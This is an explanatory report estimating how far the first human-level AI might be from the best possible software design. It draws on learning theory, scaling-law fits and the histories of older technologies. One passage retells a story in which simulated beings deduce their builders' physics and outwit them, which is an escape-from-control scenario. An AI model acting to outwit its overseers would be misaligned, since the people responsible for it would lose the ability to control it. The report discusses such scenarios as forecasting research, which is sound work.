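# How far the first human-level AI will be from the best possible design

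## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A human-level AI is a system that can do roughly everything a capable person can do by thinking, and about as well. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The first one will use a particular design, set of chips and body of training data. Its design only has to be good enough to reach the human standard, so there is no guarantee that it will be a good one.

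The question is how much more the owners of the first AI to match people generally could get out of the same chips by changing only the software. If the best possible design would get twice as much out of them, the first human-level AI is already close to the limit, but if it would get a million times as much, that AI is a crude early version, and the years after its arrival could bring larger changes than the years before.

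The idea that the first such machine would soon look primitive goes back at least to the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" but declined to guess what principles its successors would use. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined asking the machine to design "a far more economical and larger machine". This report is about the first of those improvements, which means making better use of existing hardware rather than adding more.

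### Architecture, training and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. A system's architecture is its general design before it has learned anything, including its components and how information flows between them. A learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and training is the long computation in which it does so. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. Running the model means using it after training, with its parameters fixed, to produce an answer or a plan of action one token at a time.

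A system's content is the facts, skills and routines it has learned, and its representation is the form in which it stores and organises them. For example, suppose one pupil memorises the times tables up to twelve and another learns long multiplication. Both can give seven times eight, but only the method extends to 37 times 46, and it takes up far less room than a table that went that far. Two systems with the same architecture may differ in this way, so representation has to be considered separately when estimating how much improvement is possible.

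In this subject, "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more or better chips, including architecture, training methods, data and ways of using a trained model.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard network takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running it takes about 200 billion FLOP for each token it produces.

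Researchers compare better software with more chips by converting both into effective compute. Suppose a team needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that scores 70% on some exam, and then finds a change to the training method that halves the compute needed. The team's budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is now worth 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Another change of the same size would bring it to 4 × 10²⁴, if the two gains multiply. Tom Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the formula effective compute = software × physical compute. The software term is measured relative to a chosen date. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

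The measure has two weaknesses. It works only if enough computation with the old software would have reached the same result, but a new idea might achieve something that no amount of computation could have achieved before. The size of the gain can also depend on the scale of the training run, so a claim that one design is "twenty times better" means little without the scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes experiments comparing the transformer, an architecture in which each token can draw directly on the tokens before it, with the older LSTM, which reads text in order and carries forward a compressed memory. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

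Efficiency comes in two forms. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given capability, and sample efficiency is how little data it takes. A method can be efficient in one sense but not the other. For example, one that goes through the same book a hundred times may need less data but more computation.

The ceiling is the best performance any software could achieve on given hardware and data. Headroom is how much software could still improve on fixed hardware, counting from the first human-level system. Plausible estimates of headroom vary so widely that people usually state them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Four orders of magnitude, for example, is a factor of 10,000. Davidson's report gives a best guess of four orders of magnitude for the gap between AI that could readily perform a fifth of all cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic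 value) and AI that could perform all of them. That figure is not an estimate of headroom, because headroom begins where that gap ends.

The returns to research, r, link headroom to time. The value of r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on software quadruples its efficiency, while if r is one half, the same doubling improves efficiency by only about 40%.

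### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who expect rapid change after human-level AI tend to claim together that large improvements are possible, that someone will find them quickly, and that the first system is already powerful in absolute terms. Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false, as the example of a single imaginary data centre shows.

Suppose the first human-level system needs a whole data centre to do the work of one competent engineer, and perfect software would get 10,000 times as much work from the same chips. Suppose also that every step towards that software takes a year-long training run, and that most of the runs fail. Large improvements would be possible, but nobody would have them soon, and one extra engineer would change very little in the meantime.

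If instead only a threefold improvement were possible, the staff would make all of it within a month. Improvement would be quick but small, and it would end with the building's staff doing the work of three engineers.

Or suppose the model with 100 billion parameters from the example above already has the best possible software. If training lasted 100 days, the same chips, at the same utilization, can produce about 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. If a person's daily work takes a million tokens, that is enough for a workforce of 300,000 as soon as training ends. Even with no headroom, the owner gains a workforce the size of a very large company's. Davidson's report likewise distinguishes capability from the number of copies: AI can "readily perform" a task when it is capable enough, but can "readily automate" it only when there are also enough copies to replace everyone who does it.

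Forecasters combine these claims in different ways. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post from a project on modelling AI risk, tabulates several well-known positions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected an intelligence explosion but no sudden jump in ability around the human level. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected both. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on whether better architectures come from a few large ideas or many small ones, expected neither, but still thought the economy might come to double every few weeks or months.

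Even if we knew the headroom exactly, we would not know how long it would take to use up. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress, including post-training, cuts the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Headroom of 10,000-fold would last four years at the central rate, about thirteen at the low end, and a little over two at the high end. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and thinks most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. These estimates also assume a steady rate, which might change once AI systems carry out the research.

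### A blurred starting line

If headroom is measured from the first human-level system, estimating it requires deciding when that system arrives, and there is no agreement on when that is. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told George Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. Musser adds that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Pocket calculators, for example, are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A system can advance along one dimension for years without reaching any obvious threshold on the other.

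GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, shows how uneven the profile can be. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. These percentages alone do not show how a person would do on the same tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing code and 99.9% with code that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This difference matters for headroom because the model was the same, and a better way of using it closed most of the gap to a perfect score. Whether "the system" has matched people depends partly on how much of the surrounding software one counts as part of it.

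OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman offered no test for AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes these remarks as proof that the word has become a marketing term. Brockman also could not say whether the first model to qualify was the previous one, Astra, or would be the next one, according to an interview summary by 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

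Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had made a more careful case for "yes" in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February. They ask for the kind of evidence that people accept from one another. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises their three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. Frontier models had met the first two, and few humans meet the last. A body is not required, nor is perfection, since no person is perfect. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too," Chen said.

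Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was still two to three years away, by which he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he expects AGI to think consistently and produce original ideas, and finds current models lacking in both. This standard is stricter than the one in *Nature*, which tolerates gaps because individual people have them. "About everything a capable person can do" is closer to Hassabis's standard, under which the more natural verdict for December 2026 is that models exceed experts in some fields, fall short in others, and have not clearly reached human level.

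Another objection comes from Joscha Bach, also an early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. Chen and colleagues reply to such demands that efficiency is not part of the definition of general intelligence. They seem right, since a system that matches people inefficiently still matches them. Bach's objection therefore belongs under headroom, as a reason to think that a great deal of improvement remains.

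Estimates of headroom depend on the date assigned to the first human-level AI. If Brockman is right, headroom is measured from about now; if Hassabis is right, it is measured from late 2028 or 2029, after two or three more years of software progress. At Epoch AI's central rate, that progress would reduce the headroom by a factor of 100 to 1,000 if the ceiling stays where it is. Two people who agree about the best possible design could therefore differ by two or three orders of magnitude because they measured from different models. Naming the system and the date with every estimate avoids this confusion.

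The leading candidates for the basis of such a system in 2026 are large language models with further training in step-by-step reasoning. The transformer, introduced in 2017, remains the standard architecture among models whose designs are public. Some, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 does not look very different, as an algorithm, from GPT-2, which is nearly six years older. Data and scale have changed more. Training data has gone from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written material, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors.

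### The steps of the estimate

An estimate of headroom, and of what follows from it, takes six steps.

1. Set a ceiling. Theory describes ideal learners that no real one could beat, but a learner too costly for any real chip puts the ceiling too high to be useful.
2. Consult comparable cases, both older technologies and earlier programs that first matched people at a single task. The cases that come to mind most easily are often the ones that improved most.
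3. Compare AI training with the human brain, a learner that manages on far less text. The research group Forethought leans on this comparison in its own estimates, and the result depends heavily on whether one counts evolution as part of the brain's training.
4. Inspect current models for waste in how they store and organise knowledge, and past progress for the size of the ideas that produced it. Finding waste is easier than finding a way to remove it.
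5. Convert headroom into speed, using the rate of software progress and the returns to research. Extending the present rate in a straight line is the usual error here, and it can mislead in either direction.
6. Check for bottlenecks. New methods need trials on scarce chips, and if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests, then extra researchers without extra computation may achieve less than their numbers promise.

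## What an optimal learner would be, and whether there is one

A perfect learner is the natural candidate for an upper limit on how good an AI design can be. In the early 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out how a reasoner with unlimited computing power should predict the next item in any series of observations. His method is now called Solomonoff induction, and there is a proven limit on how many mistakes such a reasoner would make. However, the method does not account for how much computation a prediction takes, which causes most of the trouble when people use it to judge real machines.

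### Solomonoff induction

Suppose the observations arrive as a string of zeros and ones. This is no real restriction, since any text or picture can take that form. The method has four steps:

1. Take every program that could run on some fixed general-purpose computer and print zeros and ones.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every bit of its length, so that a program of ℓ bits gets 2^−ℓ.
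3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the observations so far.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote among the programs that are left.

For example, suppose the string so far is 0101010101. The program "repeat 01 forever" might take 20 bits, and "print 01 five times, then print only ones" might take 30. Both fit, but the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, the learner would predict a zero next with 99.9% probability. If a one arrived instead, the shorter program would be ruled out and only the longer one would remain. If the source involves chance, the programs give probabilities instead of definite bits, and each program loses more weight the lower the probability it gave to the bit that arrived.

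The bound on errors follows from the weights. Suppose the observations come from a program of K bits. That program keeps its starting weight of 2^−K, so the combined forecast gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^−K, however long the sequence runs. That probability is the product of the probabilities the forecast gives to each bit. Every time the forecast gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, and this can happen at most K times. A 1,000-bit program can therefore cause at most 1,000 such mistakes. For sources that involve chance, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities add up, on average, to at most about 0.35 × K over all time.

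So the number of errors depends on the complexity of the source and not on the length of the record. The bound doesn't specify when the errors occur. It also depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The two lengths differ by at most the length of a translator between the languages. That difference hardly matters over a million observations but can outweigh everything else over ten.

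No computer can carry out the method exactly. At any moment, some programs will have printed all the data seen so far but nothing more. They may be about to print the next bit, or they may be stuck in an endless loop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. Running all the programs for longer gives better approximations, but the computer can never determine how good they are.

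Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible, but it still takes far too much computation to be practical. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a language with only five instructions. Each further instruction multiplies the number of programs by about four and a half. At a hundred instructions, which is still very short for a program, there would be more than 10⁶⁰.

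Solomonoff induction is thus an upper limit on sample efficiency. Headroom concerns fixed hardware, and the best learner that any real hardware can run must fall short of this limit by an unknown amount. People also disagree about how far humans are from the limit. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, holds that humans are already near it, while Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that they are far from it.

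### An ideal reasoner and a falling apple

Yudkowsky's best-known case for this is a short story from 2008, "That Alien Message". In a world whose people are much cleverer than we are, the stars begin to blink in patterns that turn out to be pictures. The senders are the rather slow-witted builders of a simulation in which these people live. With years to think between pictures, the people work out the physics of the builders' universe from a handful of images, and they eventually outwit the builders. Yudkowsky also claims that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, although perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

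The blogger titotal, a physicist, replied in 2023 with "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?", which examines what the frames would contain. A reasoner with no other knowledge might notice that the apple speeds up steadily. A rule of constant acceleration describes that, and nothing in the frames favours curved spacetime over this simpler rule.

Solomonoff's theory mostly supports titotal. Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of the ideal reasoner, because it considers every program before the first frame arrives. But the weight it gives each program matters more, and longer programs start with less. If a program that contains general relativity is 500 bits longer than one with a rule of constant acceleration, it starts with 2^500 times less weight, and the frames would have to supply 500 bits of evidence to make up the difference. Near the Earth's surface,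 relativity corrects Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion. If the apple falls through a thousand pixels, their predictions would differ by about a millionth of a pixel.

Three colour frames from a one-megapixel camera hold 72 million bits, but nearly all of them describe the look of the apple and the grass. The error bound does not support Yudkowsky's claim either, because it covers only predictions. Two theories that agree about everything the camera can register will predict the same frames, so a reasoner could predict every frame perfectly without ever learning which theory is right.

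Yudkowsky's broader point still holds. People get much less out of their observations than the observations contain, and more thought can replace some experiments. Einstein reached general relativity with few new measurements. He started from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, and he checked the result against a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But he also knew two centuries of physics, as the first human-level AI will, so knowing how much an AI could learn from three frames helps little in estimating headroom. It would be more useful to know how much remains undiscovered in the data already collected, and how much computation it would take to find it.

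### What the limit theorems leave open

People who doubt that intelligence can improve very far sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Suppose a rule assigns a yes or a no to every combination of three yes-or-no inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for six of the eight combinations. That leaves four possibilities for the other two answers. If all four are equally likely, every method of guessing gets half of those answers right on average, including a method that always picks the least plausible option. The same holds for larger problems, so no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible rules.

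Nearly all of those rules are patternless tables, though, and in a world governed by them science would be impossible and brains would be useless. Wolpert's theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff's weights, because they favour short programs from the start. The theorem rules out a learner that is best in every conceivable world, but it has no bearing on how far the first human-level AI will be from the best learner for our world.

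Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a computable method could keep most of the generality of Solomonoff's, and proved that any such method must be complicated. For any computable predictor, one can build a source that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each forecast. The predictor is wrong at every step, though the source's program is only slightly longer than the predictor's. A predictor that can learn every source of up to n bits must therefore be roughly n bits long or longer. Legg also proved that when n is above a certain limit, nobody can prove within a given formal system that a particular predictor can learn all these sources. The limit would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system.

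A very capable AI may not need a vast and intricate design. A lemma in the same paper shows that one short predictor can learn to predict every source whose nth bit can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps. Legg calls the remaining sources "practically impossible to compute", since their three-hundredth bit might take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The short predictor is no use in practice either. After a hundred observations it would have to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. No one yet knows whether a learner can be both short and fast on the sources that matter. The theorem also concerns a predictor's length before it has seen any data, so it is a result about architecture. A trained model may need a great deal of content even if its architecture is short.

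Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 seems instead to suggest unlimited headroom, because it shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is exponentially faster on all inputs beyond some size, and so on without end. But Blum constructed these problems to have this property, and a faster program may pull ahead only on inputs larger than any computer will ever receive. He later proved that no general procedure leads from a program to a much faster one. Some everyday tasks have a proven minimum number of steps. Sorting n items by comparing them in pairs requires about n × log₂ n comparisons, and merge sort has nearly achieved this since 1945, leaving almost no headroom.

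Theorists often call a method optimal if it comes within a constant factor of the best possible, even when that factor is enormous. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single program that is optimal in this sense for every problem whose answers are quick to check. It runs all programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's may take 10³⁰¹ times as long to finish.

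Some things can be learned from little data, but only with vast computation. This is the theoretical result that bears most directly on the ceiling. For example, a modern cipher can turn a 128-bit key into an endless stream of random-looking bits. A few hundred of those bits are enough, in principle, to identify the key, so the ideal reasoner would predict the rest without error. As far as anyone knows, a real machine would have to try a good share of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, though nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

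*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) proves that limited memory can restrict what a learner achieves even when data is unlimited. The learner reads an endless stream that contains only valid strings from an unknown artificial language and eventually includes all of them. A machine with s internal states could recognise the language. The learner can identify the language exactly if its memory grows exponentially with s, but if its memory grows only as a polynomial in s, it can never do so in general, however long it reads. With polynomial memory, it can still come to produce only valid strings and to miss none longer than 2s − 2 letters. For a language that needs 50 states, any strings it misses have at most 98 letters, although there may be an enormous number of them.

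If most of what remains to be learned about the world is like the cipher, comparing a learner with Solomonoff's ideal greatly overstates the room for improvement. If it is more like the artificial language, a learner that gives up a little exactness can get most of the benefit with modest resources. We can't determine mathematically which of the two medicine or engineering is more like, so we need measurements.

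### Language models against an exact reference

Ozelim and Zenil made one such measurement in August 2026. Because they had enumerated every short program in their five-instruction language, they could weight the programs by length, discard those that contradicted the evidence, and calculate exactly what a Solomonoff-style reasoner would predict. They then gave language models the same evidence. In one kind of task, a hidden program turned inputs into outputs, and the model saw zero to eight examples before giving the output for a new input. In the other kind, the model saw a program's output one symbol at a time and had to predict whether next would come a zero, a one or the end of the output.

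The tests covered 105 set-ups, from open models with 0.8 billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The reference reasoner gave the right answer 98% of the time with four examples and every time with five. The models averaged 62% with eight examples, although the best reached 92%. The median sample efficiency was 0.40, so a typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the reference reasoner on the tasks it solved.

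A model can rank the right answer first and still be far too sure or too unsure of it, so the researchers also scored each model's fidelity, meaning how closely its whole set of probabilities matched the reference. The rank correlation between fidelity and accuracy was −0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but fidelity showed no detectable rise. Of the 46 models that exposed their probabilities, 45 were further from the reference than a crude baseline that treats the output as random keystrokes. In 69 of 81 runs, the model's probabilities were further from the reference with one example than with none.

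The fidelity result is weaker than it looks. Ozelim and Zenil told the models only that some fixed program had produced the data, without describing the language or the weights, so a model that reasoned well from other assumptions would still score badly. They also chose tasks with a range of lengths and difficulties, so the reference predicted the actual sample poorly. In the symbol-by-symbol task, 39 of 80 runs predicted the data better than the reference did. About 89% of the divergence in that task came from predicting when the output would end, where the selection had distorted the reference most. The commercial models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, because their providers reveal probabilities only in those modes.

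The figure of 0.40 is easier to interpret, but it too has a narrow scope. It leaves out tasks that a model never solved. No task offered more than eight examples, so the test could not measure a model that needed a hundred. The tasks may also have been too easy for the strongest models. Fable 5 got 99% right after eight examples, excluding queries blocked by a safety filter. Above all, the test measured how a finished model learns from examples in its prompt. Training is a separate process that takes trillions of tokens, and its efficiency could be far lower.

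### Reading a ceiling off a scaling law

For training, the usual evidence is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.94 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

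loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the cost of a limited model, which can store only so much per parameter. The term with D is the cost of limited training. E is what would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the researchers interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

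Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Only the last two terms are reducible, and they add up to about 0.25, or 13% of the total. By this measure, the model appears to have had very little room to improve.

This inference fails in several ways. The first is that its constants are inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for publication had made the formula even less accurate. Their refit gives E as 1.82.

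| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 0.16 |

The predicted loss for Chinchilla hardly changes from row to row, but the reducible part shrinks by more than a third. The data constrain the total loss much better than its division into reducible and irreducible parts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) show that E is sensitive to how parameters are counted. When they shifted every model's parameter count up or down by a constant, as might happen if researchers disagreed about which parameters to include, the fitted E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897. They call this a gentle rise, which is fair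 for their purpose, because they were testing whether the advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter holds up, and it mostly does. But the range is very large for anyone estimating the distance to E. At a loss of 1.95, it would put the reducible part anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.4.

The form of the equation is also in doubt. Simply adding the terms implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that this is wrong, and that the errors grow when models are very large or very small for the amount of training they get. On the paper's own training runs, the standard formula's predictions of the largest models' loss were off by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for a version with one extra exponent. An error of 5% in a loss near 2 is about 0.1, a large part of the quantity in question. *Predicting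 Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the standard formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates.

Even with the form settled, many sets of constants fit about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of training runs for fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returns, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

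Researchers therefore get E by extending a curve to infinite model size and infinite data, and nobody has measured the entropy it is supposed to represent. The true entropy could be much lower. Suppose a web page gives a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so they add almost nothing to the entropy of the text, and an ideal reasoner would predict them. No language model of practical size could, so the fitted E would include the loss on those digits as if it were irreducible. Ciphers, the outputs of programs and the results of long calculations all raise the fitted E in the same way.

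Even if E were exactly right, a small reducible loss could hide a large difference in capability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are routine. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 1% where a perfect reasoner would be certain. The model would fail nearly every such inference, yet this would add only 0.0046 to its loss, less than a fiftieth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

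Chinchilla is a real example. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model four times as large, with the same amount of computation and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.08 lower on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of that gain may come from test passages that leaked into the larger training set. They were less concerned about leakage on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and so made nearly a fifth fewer errors. Loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure the effect of what developers add after this stage of training, such as practice in step-by-step reasoning or the surrounding code that made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

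The formula can also convert loss into effective compute, and by that measure the headroom is large. To halve the reducible loss with the 2022 constants, developers would need about 7.7 times as many parameters and 12 times as much data, or roughly 90 times the computation. To cut it to a tenth, from 0.25 to 0.025, they would need about 3 million times the computation, or about 400,000 times with the constants from the 2024 refit. Better software that achieved the same reduction on the original chips would count as five or six orders of magnitude of progress. As the loss approaches E, the equivalent computation grows without limit, so the formula puts no ceiling on effective compute. An estimate of headroom in those units is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which capability the extra computation is meant to produce.

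## What the first versions of older technologies suggest

Theory gives no usable upper limit on how good AI can be, so forecasters often compare how good other inventions were when they first worked with how good they later became. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes several regularities Korzekwa noticed while studying inventions for the research group AI Impacts.

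The first version of a new device is almost always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first patient treated with penicillin died because the equipment for purifying the drug made too little of it. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed completely after three weeks. At that rate, a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The next working cable, in 1866, carried about eight words a minute, roughly 80 times as many.

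Progress also tends to speed up after the first version of a technology appears. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the first laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for over 15 years, by Korzekwa's figures. Conventional explosives gained only 20% in energy per unit of mass during the century before the first nuclear weapon, but by 1960 some nuclear devices had 1,000 times the energy density of the first one. Telecommunications performance, measured by bandwidth times distance, went from doubling every six years to every two years once fibre optics arrived.

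Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors racing towards a milestone improve whatever the milestone requires and sacrifice the rest. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, in a converted bomber. They could give up its ability to carry bombs for the range they needed, and they crash-landed in Ireland. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his competitors were attempting more practical designs, which were harder to get working. Once a device exists, its makers can add the easy improvements they skipped, and they learn faster because they have something to test. If AI follows the same course, Korzekwa expects important new methods to appear first in systems that are generally poor, and rapid progress to follow soon afterwards.

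He did not test these patterns statistically, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. He also gives computer hardware as a clear counterexample to the pattern that progress speeds up, since it has improved remarkably smoothly through several changes of underlying technology. This exception matters because few industries are closer to AI.

The numbers are also less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*, which uses data that Korzekwa collected, gives a doubling time of four months for the laser's first 15 years, while Korzekwa gives six months. Over 15 years, doubling every six months multiplies intensity by about a billion, and doubling every four months multiplies it by about 35 trillion. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than 30,000, though they rest on much the same evidence. Both still imply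 that the first laser was extremely crude by later standards.

### Steam engines and fission bombs

For some technologies, physics sets a limit that we can calculate and compare with the first version. Without such a limit, we can know that later versions were much better than the first, but not how far the first was from the best possible.

A steam engine turns part of the heat from its fuel into work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the largest possible fraction depends only on the two temperatures the engine runs between. In modern terms, it is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which began pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, used steam at about 100 °C and cold water at perhaps 20 °C. The limit is then 1 − 293/373, or 21%. Newcomen's engine converted about 0.5%, so a perfect engine between the same temperatures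 would have done about 40 times as much work with the same coal.

Engineers were slow to use that room for improvement. When John Smeaton tested engines around Newcastle in 1769, nearly 60 years after Newcomen's first engine, the typical one was hardly better. Each stroke cooled the cylinder to condense the steam, and the next stroke wasted heat warming it again. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and raised efficiency to about 3%. By the 1830s the best pumping engines in Cornwall, which used steam at higher pressure, reached about 12%. The best steam power plants today reach about 47% with steam at 600 °C, for which Carnot's limit is about 65%.

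The total gain in efficiency since 1712 is therefore about 90-fold. Hotter steam, which required stronger boilers and better metals, tripled the theoretical limit. The remaining factor of about 30 came from designs that got closer to the limit, and this part corresponds to headroom. Nobody in 1712 could have estimated it, because Carnot's formula for the limit came 112 years later. AI does not yet have an equivalent formula.

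A fission bomb's efficiency can be measured by the share of its nuclear fuel that reacts before the explosion blows the rest apart. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about as much energy as 17,500 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and released the equivalent of about 15,000 tonnes, so less than a kilogram reacted, or about 1.3%. The Nagasaki bomb, which used a different design, contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and roughly a sixth of it reacted. If all the fuel had reacted, the Hiroshima bomb would have released about 75 times as much energy, and the Nagasaki bomb about six times as much.

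The same project produced both designs within weeks of each other, and the more efficient one exploded first, in a test in New Mexico in July 1945. An estimate of headroom can thus vary more than tenfold depending on which design counts as the first version. The same could happen with AI if two laboratories reached human level in the same month by different methods.

Korzekwa considers nuclear weapons the clearest exception to his rule that first versions are poor. The Manhattan Project had to deliver a usable weapon quickly, secretly and from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those pressures they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. He therefore accepts that a multi-billion-dollar effort, perhaps by a government, could make the first version of some AI capability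 powerful enough to be a global risk.

### Algorithms

Algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, are closer to AI than engines are, and improving them requires changing only software. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family solve the same problem, and one is an improvement over another if its number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger.

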